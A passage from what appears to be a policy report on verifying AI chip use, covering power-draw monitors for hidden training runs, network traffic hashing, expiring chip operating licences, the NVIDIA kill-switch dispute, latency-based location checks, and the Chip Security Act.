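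Even that alarm rate would give the verifier about 27,000 false alarms a day if it held for each of 10,000 GPUs in a data centre, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. Kimpson also used one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, and did not test an owner who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

The method depends heavily on a recording of permitted work from the owner's chips. If the recording accidentally leaves out one kind of work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier notices. But an owner can cause a failure that nobody notices by training a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one of the disguised runs. The monitor still caught openly run training, so a test with that kind of training would not have revealed the problem. The verifier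 therefore has to control what the machine does during the recording.

Kimpson also assumes that the owner cannot touch the sensor. In the owner's building, the sensor would need its own protection, such as seals or a guarded enclosure. A power meter for the whole building is easier to protect but far less precise, because 1% of the chips would use roughly 1% of the power, and ordinary variation could hide a difference that small.

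### Recording the network traffic

An owner who trains a hidden model usually wants to use it somewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must give the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it by repeating the computation.

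If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one in a thousand, regardless of the total traffic. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one in a hundred.

The device removes the need for a chip maker whom both sides trust. Passive optical splitters let the owner see exactly what goes to the verifier, so each side can check the hashes with its own equipment. The device also rewrites details such as message timing and the free fields in message headers, where an owner could hide information. Both sides together generate the random numbers for this, so neither can choose them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

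The taps do not stop hidden work, but they make it hard to get the results out. An owner could still send instructions in by hiding them in a prompt, since users can write anything there. The proposal also depends on somebody watching the building for other cables, radios and people carrying storage devices. Taps inside the data centre, on the links between chips, could record the computation more directly, but Cankaya and colleagues leave these to later work.

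Together, these measures mean that an owner hiding a training run would have to make it fit the declared jobs, the current drawn and the recorded traffic, and pass challenges at times the owner cannot predict. Baker and colleagues still expect owners to be able to get round technical measures until researchers improve them substantially.

None of these measures covers an undeclared data centre. To find one, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement. Governments could start using these methods sooner than they could redesign a chip, but how well the methods work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are to its owner.

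## When the owner refuses: operating licences and off-switches

An owner can refuse any of these checks. It can leave a challenge unanswered, withhold the traffic that matches a hash, or stop sending attestation reports. How much refusing hurts the owner depends on whether its chips keep working afterwards.

Confidential computing does not guarantee that a system will keep running (availability), but a tenant who loses one machine can rent another. A verifier worries more about a chip that keeps running while its owner ignores the rules, because the verifier can then complain but cannot enforce them.

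### Why the chips would have to fail closed

Governments can fine those who refuse an order. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports on a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of AI models that cost 100 million dollars or more to train, with fines of up to 20 million dollars a day. The bill concerns models rather than chips, and somebody at the developer has to carry out the order. The threat of fines may be enough to make a company with offices and bank accounts in the United States comply, but it does little to deter a smuggler or a state that has left a treaty.

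The penalty for those owners has to come from the hardware. A system fails closed if it stops when a required check is missing, and fails open if it carries on. Today's GPUs fail open with respect to any regulator, and an owner can avoid a command to stop by taking them offline. If they failed closed, an owner who took them offline would eventually lose the use of them.

An operating licence applies this idea by letting the chip work only while it holds a signed permission that expires. The verifier, or an authority acting for it, decides whether to issue the next one. CNAS sees two main uses for licences, against owners who acquired chips in breach of an export agreement and against owners who refuse legally required verification. The second use helps enforce measures that depend on the owner's cooperation, because an owner who ignores a challenge can be denied its next licence.

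O'Gara and colleagues also consider letting a chip without a licence run at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely, which would do less harm to an honest owner whose renewal failed to arrive. But the reduction has to be drastic. A site whose chips all run at a tenth of their speed can do as much computation as one that hides a tenth of its capacity. For Gloria Z's 10,000 GPUs, a tenth of the capacity was enough to reach MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

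A simple licence gives the verifier no information about what the chip computes. An owner in good standing could train a forbidden model on fully licensed chips, so the verifier needs some other reason to suspect it, such as a failed inspection or a gap in the accounts. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests that later versions could permit only particular workloads or model weights, but leaves that to future work.

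### One licence from request to expiry

The details vary between proposals, but a licence that the chip has to request works roughly as follows:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, called a nonce, that it has never used before, and sends it out as a request.
2. The owner passes the request to the licensing authority, over a network or on a storage device. Nobody has to trust the owner with this step, since a changed request only produces a licence that doesn't fit.
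3. The authority decides whether this owner should have the use of this chip. If so, it signs a message containing the nonce and an amount of work.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into it, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. If both are right, it adds the amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

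The nonce stops an owner from reusing a licence, because an old licence matches only an old request. It also lets the chip confirm that a licence is recent without knowing the date, because the authority can't have signed the number before the chip produced it. With 128-bit nonces, accidental repeats are not a practical concern. A million chips with 10,000 security blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new one matches any of them is about 1 in 10²⁵.

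Licences can also work without a request. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a scheme in which the authority sends out numbered licences in advance, each made out to one chip. The chip accepts a licence only if the licence number is higher than any it has used before. This suits isolated data centres, whose owners could email a list of chip identifiers and load the licences later. However, the chip then needs a permanent record of the numbers it has used, which the owner must not be able to wind back.

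Fuses can provide such a record because nobody can restore a blown fuse. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits allow a licence every 18 days for five years, and 30 bits allow one every two months.

### Counting work instead of days

A licence that ends on a date is only as reliable as the owner's clock. Petrie's firmware scheme avoids this by counting clock cycles, the pulses that time the chip's own steps. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles per second, a round figure for a current GPU.

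An owner who slows the clock makes a licence measured in cycles last longer but gets no more work out of it. Petrie prefers cycles to a count of arithmetic operations because cycles are closest to time in use, which is simple to write into a regulation, and because every AI chip can already count them. A chip also has several clocks, so it can compare them for signs of tampering. If the readings disagree, the owner has to lose something, such as the rest of the current licence. Otherwise the owner could keep trying until an attempt worked.

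A chip that counts cycles uses up its licence even while it sits idle with the power on, so its owner can't save up allowance as they could with the embedded security blocks. The owner can still stockpile unused numbered licences, so Petrie proposes that the authority issue more only after an attestation report shows that the chip has used its old ones.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose a state seizes a data centre, or an owner abandons an agreement. The authority stops issuing licences, but the chips still hold whatever remains of the last ones. The most work they can then do is

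W = N × r × L

where N is the number of chips, r the speed of each and L the length of a licence in seconds of running time. Short licences keep W small but leave honest owners more exposed if the authority's service fails. The table uses Gloria Z's 10,000 GPUs, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and assumes that owners top up each chip to a full licence whenever half of it remains.

| Licence length | Longest outage that stops no chip | Most work after the last renewal |
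|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 6 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 30 days | 15 days | 26 × 10²⁴ operations |

Licences lasting several days, as Petrie suggests for the embedded design, would leave a site of this size with enough allowance for at least one run above MIRI's threshold after the cut-off. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, licences would have to last no more than about three hours to prevent this. If the threshold were the European Union's 10²⁵ operations, weekly licences would be short enough for the smaller site. A lower threshold requires shorter licences, which put honest owners at greater risk of disruption, so a regime with a low threshold needs a licensing service that almost never fails.

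### A firmware update or thousands of blocks

The firmware scheme's main advantage is speed. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a maker could have a proof of concept in three months, a sturdier version in six, and the scheme on chips within a year. The scheme needs firmware verification, protection against loading older firmware, and permanent memory that an owner can't easily rewrite. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 already has all three. More secure hardware would take two to four years.

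New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware already loaded. Chips already sold would get it only if their owners installed it, and few would want to. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty, or of favourable treatment when the owner next applies to buy chips. Both matter to an ordinary customer, but someone holding smuggled GPUs has no warranty and isn't applying to buy chips. The update would therefore reach the owners who cause the least worry, and the other chips would still fail open.

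An owner may also be able to exploit old firmware. A chip can store a minimum version number that only goes up, which stops earlier firmware from loading, but any signed release that meets the minimum still works. If one of those releases has a flaw that lets the owner avoid the licence check, the owner can keep using it indefinitely by never raising the minimum.

The firmware scheme also puts the check in one place, so an owner who disables either the counter or the part that stops the chip can use the chip fully. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches* avoid this weakness because each has its own nonce, allowance and small job to control. One block might do additions, and another might steer data left or right according to the first bit of an address. If only some blocks stop, the chip produces wrong answers. Petrie argues that this reverses the defender's usual disadvantage of having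 to win every time while an attacker needs to win only once.

| | Firmware licence (2024) | Embedded security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Once, in the chip's firmware | In thousands of separate circuits |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |
| Time needed | Within a year | Years to design and make, then longer to replace older chips |
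| Space on the chip | None | About 0.5% for 10,000 blocks |
| After a power cut | The unused part of the current licence is lost | The unused allowance is lost |
| Failure that frees many chips | A flawed release, or a stolen signing key | A flaw common to all blocks, or a stolen signing key |

The blocks need little silicon because their parts are simple. The circuit that checks signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator takes fewer than 100. Arranging thousands of blocks among the chip's normal circuits is harder, and Petrie concedes that it could complicate the layout. Only the leading chip designers can do this work. A mistake in the blocks could stop chips whose owners have valid licences. Engineers would also have to audit the finished layout for routes that avoid the blocks, since an owner could rewrite its software to use only those routes.

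Petrie also analyses the block design that uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also knows. A request names 50 of them, and a valid answer gives their values. Each answer reveals some of the secret bits, so these blocks would renew monthly. After five years about half the bits would be exposed, and Petrie estimates that an owner guessing once a second would then need about a year to forge one answer. An owner who could keep drawing new requests until an easy one came up would need less time. The variant therefore works better as a second line of defence behind the cryptographic blocks than as a replacement for them.

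### What owners have to fear

An honest owner who accepts a licence becomes dependent on somebody else's service. If the network fails for longer than the allowance lasts, the chips stop. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes satellite links as one emergency channel. It also considers someone destroying every copy of the authority's signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Most owners would never experience either failure, but if one happened, a hospital that runs its scans on rented GPUs would have to stop along with AI developers, because the licence counts cycles regardless of what they are used for.

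Owners also have to worry that whoever issues licences could withhold them for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a trade dispute. Petrie's firmware paper treats the ability to halt chips on a large scale as a benefit, since regulators could delay licences for everyone if a dangerous capability appeared. A foreign buyer will see the same power as a threat. The paper proposes keeping the decision away from chip makers, who might approve licences to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal, but this concentrates the power in government.

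Finally, a thief who copied the signing keys could write unlimited licences. The thief could not use the keys to turn off anybody's chips, because the design has no "off" command. Someone who wanted to stop an owner's chips would have to block renewals until the allowance ran out, destroy the keys or exploit a flaw in the blocks. So the scheme is harder to abuse quickly than a remote switch, though a week offline would do an owner about the same harm either way.

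### NVIDIA, Beijing and the kill switch

These fears became a public dispute in the summer of 2025. In May, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had described a plan to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration had let sales to China resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely, and also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking. According to TRT World (2025), the regulators based the summons on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

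NVIDIA told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The regulators' statement offered no technical evidence that they do. But the suspicion would be justified if Washington required the chips to have operating licences, because an American authority could then stop Chinese data centres by not renewing their licences.

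In August the company rejected the idea altogether. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered strong encryption but kept a way in for the authorities. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The post compares a kill switch to a dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It accepts tools such as "find my phone" because they are optional and the user controls them.

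The argument is strongest on single points of failure. A licensing authority would be one, as Petrie acknowledges by including stolen and destroyed keys in his list of threats. The Clipper comparison fits less well, because Clipper existed to let the government read private messages, while a licence gives the authority no access to anything on the chip. Much of the post is also about secret mechanisms. Its author is right that owners should not have to accept them, but a published licensing scheme would not be secret. The parking-brake comparison holds even for a published scheme, because a driver who knows about the remote control still doesn't have full control of the car.

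NVIDIA has commercial reasons both for and against such controls. In its post, NVIDIA warns that kill switches would damage trust in American technology, and buyers who distrust a chip may choose a competitor's. But Petrie notes that a licence might let a company sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. NVIDIA has since become less insistent on customers' consent, at least for monitoring. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes a requirement that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States install NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports the identity and location of their GPUs but doesn't disable them.

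### The owner's override

The dispute over who should have final control of a machine is older than AI chips. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and a consortium of hardware companies planned to give personal computers protected memory, secure key storage and remote attestation, under the name "trusted computing". Schoen (2003) criticised the plan in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He accepted that the hardware would make PCs safer, but objected that attestation made no distinction between showing an owner that a virus had altered the machine and showing a stranger that the owner had altered it.

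Schoen thought computer owners normally benefited when strangers couldn't tell what software they ran. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers who preferred another set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. With attestation, the banks would have known and could have refused to serve them. He feared that companies with market power would use attestation to shut out competitors, force advertising on people and lock up their documents.

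His remedy was an "owner override", which would let someone physically present at the computer make it produce any attestation the owner chose, true or not. A virus couldn't use the override, so owners would still learn of attacks, but no outsider could use an attestation to dictate their choice of software. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described the idea a year earlier, while he was still working it out. Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) welcomed the proposal as a way to avoid most of the harm and keep most of the security.

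An unsigned blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), replied that the override made remote attestation pointless. It compared the override to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. The post argued that if people disliked attestation, it would be simpler to leave it out.

Which side is right depends on who reads the attestation report. An owner checking its own servers loses nothing by having an override, since it has no reason to deceive itself. But an override makes the report useless to an outside verifier, because it would give a dishonest owner, as a standard feature, the same ability to falsify reports that TEE.fail achieved with 1,000 dollars of equipment. Advocates of chip governance therefore can't adopt Schoen's compromise, and have to argue that the principle he defended for people's own PCs shouldn't extend to large collections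 of data-centre GPUs. CNAS tries to respect that boundary by confining the mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, though it leaves room for limited ones on consumer GPUs if these come under export control.

A licence also restricts the owner more than trusted computing did. The blog post defended attestation as voluntary because a person who disliked a service's conditions could decline the service and still run everything else on the computer. A chip that fails closed gives the owner no such choice after purchase. Defenders of licensing therefore can't use that argument, and have to explain why the public interest justifies the restriction.

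### Splitting the authority

Some of the owners' objections have at least partial technical answers. To keep one state from abusing the licences, several parties could hold separate keys, and the chip could require signatures from a set number of them. Petrie's example is two-thirds of the approved regulators. If k of n parties must sign, any k of them can grant a licence, and any n − k + 1 can block one.

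| Signatures required | Parties needed to grant a licence | Parties needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |

The first two rows show why it is hard to set the number of required signatures in a treaty between two rivals. If one signature is enough, each state can license its own chips whatever it does with them. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's data centres. A third signatory removes both problems, but only if neither side controls it. Because the chips fail closed, any deadlock among the signatories stops every chip in the scheme, including those of compliant owners.

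Owners who fear hidden functions could inspect the firmware. Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the chip makers test the design, and that a public programme pay for the flaws they find. Owners could also use attestation to confirm that their chips run the version the auditors examined. Each update would need a new inspection before its release, because CNAS wants chips to stop working until their owners install current firmware, so owners couldn't keep using their chips while they checked a new version.

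A licence request needs to carry very little information. In the numbered scheme, it can consist of a chip's identifier, though Petrie notes that a regulator could also ask about the owner, the purpose and the location. Random nonces are harder to check, because an operator can't distinguish them from encrypted data. At 16 bytes each, the nonces from 10,000 blocks come to 160 kilobytes per chip, many times Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes for a whole request. For a site with 10,000 chips that is 1.6 gigabytes per renewal, enough to make the operator of an isolated data centre suspicious. In Petrie's variant without random numbers, each block sends its identifier and a running count, so the operator could predict every request and see that it carried nothing else. But each block would need about 2,000 bits of permanent memory for daily licences over five years.

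### Foster's licensing bill

Foster's original plan would have directed US regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for keeping them from starting up without a licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He acknowledged that the licence check would be harder to build. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, covers chips' location but would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

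Foster now intends to introduce the stricter measure separately in 2027. The news site Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The measure's effect depends heavily on how the text defines "connecting". If the check happens only when a chip joins an outside network, it would fail open, because a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the chip offline. A rule closer to Foster's 2025 wording, under which an unlicensed chip doesn't start, would fail closed, but it would also expose honest owners to outages of the licensing service.

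## Proving where a chip is

The Chip Security Act depends on the US government being able to locate exported chips. Location is harder for a hostile owner to fake than most other things a chip can report, because a location check can rely partly on the speed of light. But the check also depends on the chip's key and on someone noticing when a chip stops answering, and an owner can attack both.

Export records don't prove where a chip is, because smuggling usually begins with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Satellite positioning is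 little help because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

### Timing a signed reply

Brass and Aarne proposed using communication delay instead, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). They judged it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. A basic check has three steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
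2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key certified for that chip.

The signal has travelled to the chip and back in the measured time, so the distance has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres per second) and t is the round-trip time. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of c, so the limit over fibre is about 1,000 km.

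| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, at the speed of light | At typical fibre speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

A verifier who distrusts the owner should use the larger figure. Radio signals travel at almost the full speed of light, so an owner who built a radio link could make a chip 1,500 km away answer as quickly as one at the end of 1,000 km of cable.

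Only the landmark's clock times the exchange, so an owner gains nothing by changing the date on its own machines. The random number must be one the owner can't predict, because otherwise a distant chip could send its answer before the question arrived and appear to be close by.

Suppose a company in Singapore has bought GPUs and the verifier wants to confirm that they are not in China. Hainan and the Chinese mainland are both at least roughly 2,000 km away, and light needs about 13 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. A chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds is therefore in neither place. A reply after 20 milliseconds would not rule out either one.

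Location is harder to verify near a border. To show that a chip in a data centre 150 km from the Chinese border is not in China, even a landmark next door would need the chip's reply within 1 millisecond. Each millisecond the chip spends signing the reply adds 150 km to the limit, so if signing took 5 milliseconds, the check could place the chip only within 750 km, even if it were in the same room as the landmark. The verifier could subtract the normal signing time, but an owner who found a way to make the chip sign faster could then keep it farther away than the check indicated. A safer design would have the chip set up a temporary key beforehand and use it for a quicker calculation during the timed exchange. The temporary key would also have to stay inside the chip.

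### Added delay and honest chips

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would allow. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which favours the bill, notes that delay expands the area where the chip might be. A quick reply therefore rules out distant places, but a slow one rules out very little.

This protects the verifier but can disadvantage honest owners, because a busy network can make a chip in a permitted country look as if it might be abroad. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which is safe because no genuine reply can arrive faster than the limit allows. The online discussion *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* includes a proposal to measure network delay during the check and allow for it. That would be risky if the owner could influence the measurement, because the owner could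 fake a busy network and make the verifier subtract time the signal spent travelling.

Several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within the limit that each of them sets. O'Gara and colleagues describe other ways of combining the measurements, including one that uses past data for each landmark to estimate the most likely location. Such estimates can be more precise in normal use, but they treat a slow reply as evidence that the chip is far from that landmark, so an owner can shift the estimate by delaying some replies.

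Upper limits don't have this weakness, especially if the landmarks surround the place where the chip is supposed to be. Moving the chip away from that place in any direction then puts it farther from at least one landmark, and its owner would have to speed up the reply to that landmark to hide the move. In practice the owner can hide some movement, because cables rarely run straight and an honest chip's reply therefore takes longer than the theoretical minimum. With a more direct connection, the owner could move the chip farther away without making its reply take longer.

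### A distant chip with a helper nearby

Research on distance-bounding protocols, which use timing to set an upper limit on a device's distance, distinguishes two ways of cheating. A dishonest prover (the party whose distance is being checked) may act alone from far away or have an accomplice near the landmark. A prover acting alone can seem closer only by answering early, which the random number prevents. An accomplice can answer on time if it can produce the right signature.

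An AI chip's owner can easily supply the accomplice, for example by putting an ordinary server in Malaysia to receive the landmark's messages while the GPUs are in China. As long as each GPU's key stays inside the GPU, the server has to forward every challenge to China and wait for the signature, and the delay reveals the distance. An ordinary attestation check doesn't measure this delay, so it can accept a genuine report relayed from far away.

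The check fails if the owner extracts the keys. The server in Malaysia could then sign for the missing GPUs, and one server could probably sign for thousands because each signature takes little work. The owner would still have to extract a key from every GPU it moved. The key also has to be in the part that does the computing. If it were in a separate module on the board, the owner could move the GPU and leave the module behind.

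Some distance-bounding protocols discourage a prover from using an accomplice by making it impossible to help one without giving away the prover's long-term key. This can deter someone with an electronic door pass, who may not want a friend to be able to use it at any time, but it doesn't deter a chip owner who also runs the accomplice's server, because the owner is only giving the key to itself.

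*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, addresses the risk of key extraction by identifying GPUs from physical differences in the hardware instead of stored keys. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. However, recognising a previously measured GPU is easier than resisting an owner who tries to imitate one. A fingerprint would also need to work within the timed exchange to replace a signature.

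### Chips that do not answer

A chip has to be on and connected to reply to a delay check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from IAPS, notes that these checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips. The smugglers Grunewald describes move chips at this stage. Isolated data centres raise a similar problem.

As with attestation, the verifier needs a register of chips and a rule for missing replies. Suppose a company holds 10,000 GPUs, and 2% of them are out of use on an ordinary day. If the company secretly ships 100 GPUs abroad, they could be mistaken for some of the 200 that aren't replying for ordinary reasons. A rule that the owner must account for any GPU that hasn't replied for 30 days would expose the missing ones, unless the owner had a convincing excuse. But a shell company might have vanished by then, and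 nobody would know where the chips had gone.

A covertly adversarial owner who wants to buy more chips has reason to keep the existing ones responding to location checks. An openly adversarial owner can leave them disconnected, but the exporting government still learns from the missing responses which buyer to stop supplying.

IAPS suggests using delay checks first and following up on anomalies with a video or site inspection. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. Inspectors on site can look at the chips directly.

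### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence relies on

NVIDIA has a commercial tool that could help show where a chip is. In late 2025, according to TRT World, the company was privately demonstrating an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from its communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. That December, it presented Fleet Intelligence as a GPU monitoring service for customers. Converge Digest described the service as opt-in and read-only, and reported NVIDIA's assurance that it had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. According to Infobae, NVIDIA told Reuters that the service could show which country the GPUs were in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

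The service became generally available in May 2026. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host machine sends operating data to the company's cloud and uses attestation to confirm the GPU's integrity. NVIDIA announced its requirement for overseas "neoclouds" on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate about export controls. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI processors. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that they will use the tool in audits by the US Commerce Department. NVIDIA also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

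NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has checked that figure and that NVIDIA has not given a total to compare it with. The announcement also gave no start date or list of covered chips. TechRadar found no stated penalty for refusing.

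How well the tool works against a dishonest owner depends on where its location data come from. The monitoring program is open source and runs on the owner's machine, so the owner can change what it sends. A timed reply signed inside the GPU would still be reliable, but an address or a statement from the host would be no more reliable than the owner's own claim. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not explained how it will verify location during audits. It also reports that the service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but offers attestation only on the last two. An auditor using the service to check Hopper chips such as the H100 would therefore be relying on the owner's cooperation.

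Most providers covered by the requirement will probably cooperate because they want more GPUs. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped customers get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). As with a licensing update, the desire for more GPUs gives NVIDIA leverage over regular customers but not over whoever ends up holding a smuggled GPU.

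### The choices left open in the Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a legal requirement for location verification. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and House members from both parties followed six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

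Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's view in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's announcement about neoclouds makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible, but the company has not shown that its method would withstand a hostile owner.

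Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package. He gave his approval in early December 2026, according to Eastland. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

According to Eastland, the measure would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee passed. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose among about four options, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The department would have up to a year to impose a mechanism, compared with 180 days in the version that Transformer described in 2025.

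The options differ greatly in what they assume about the owner:

| Method | Where the evidence comes from | What a dishonest owner would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company declaration | The owner | Sign a false statement |
| Inventory software without signed replies from the chip | The owner's machine | Alter the records |
| Delay check with a key in the chip | The chip and an independent server | Extract each missing chip's key, or explain its silence |
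| Site inspection | The inspector | Deceive or delay the inspector |

A declaration can still deter a company that fears prosecution, because a false one gives the government a clear offence to charge, but it does little against a shell company whose directors expect to disappear. The committee's text calls for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, but only as far as practicable. The Commerce Department could therefore choose a mechanism designed for an adversarial owner, or one that mostly records what the owner reports.

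*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also found that the 2025 draft did not specify how to verify location if somebody compromised the chip's trusted execution environment (TEE), or what would happen to users who falsified the signals. A Reuters report in The Standard says the bill would require chip makers to notify the government when they suspect diversion. That requirement helps only if the maker can tell a missing chip from one that is switched off.

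### Costs and limits in the CSET study

The most detailed recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They preferred delay checks run through one central system, with physical inspections to investigate leads. They rated delay checks as more robust than inventory tools, video inspections and inspections by mail, and as cheaper than site visits once many chips are in use.

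They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Earlier estimates vary widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested less than 1 million dollars to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about 25,000 dollars a year each, or 2.5 million to 12.5 million dollars a year in total. Spread over a million exported chips, the higher figure would be 12.50 dollars per chip per year, which is small beside the price of the hardware. An earlier demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier might not need to install them all itself.

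CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News. At the speed of light, that distance corresponds to a round trip of about 0.2 milliseconds, which leaves almost no room for network delay. This accuracy could be enough to identify a country, but not to distinguish two nearby data centres. According to the same report, well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. The check also would not identify who was using the chip. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPUs would correctly report a Malaysian location. The Commerce Department addressed remote access in separate rules in November 2026.

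CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that one organisation stay responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, so that a chip would not go untracked when a shell company closed. It also recommends that the US government certify an independent third party to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. NVIDIA ran those servers itself in the version of Fleet Intelligence it demonstrated in 2025.

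## Preventing tampering, revealing it and inspecting for it

A location check works only while the chip's key stays in the chip, and an operating licence works only while the owner cannot disable the circuit that enforces it. Both therefore need a defence against an owner who opens the hardware. Designers can make a device hard to open or alter (tamper-resistant), make it show marks if it is opened (tamper-evident), or have it erase its secrets when somebody tries to open or alter it (tamper-responsive).

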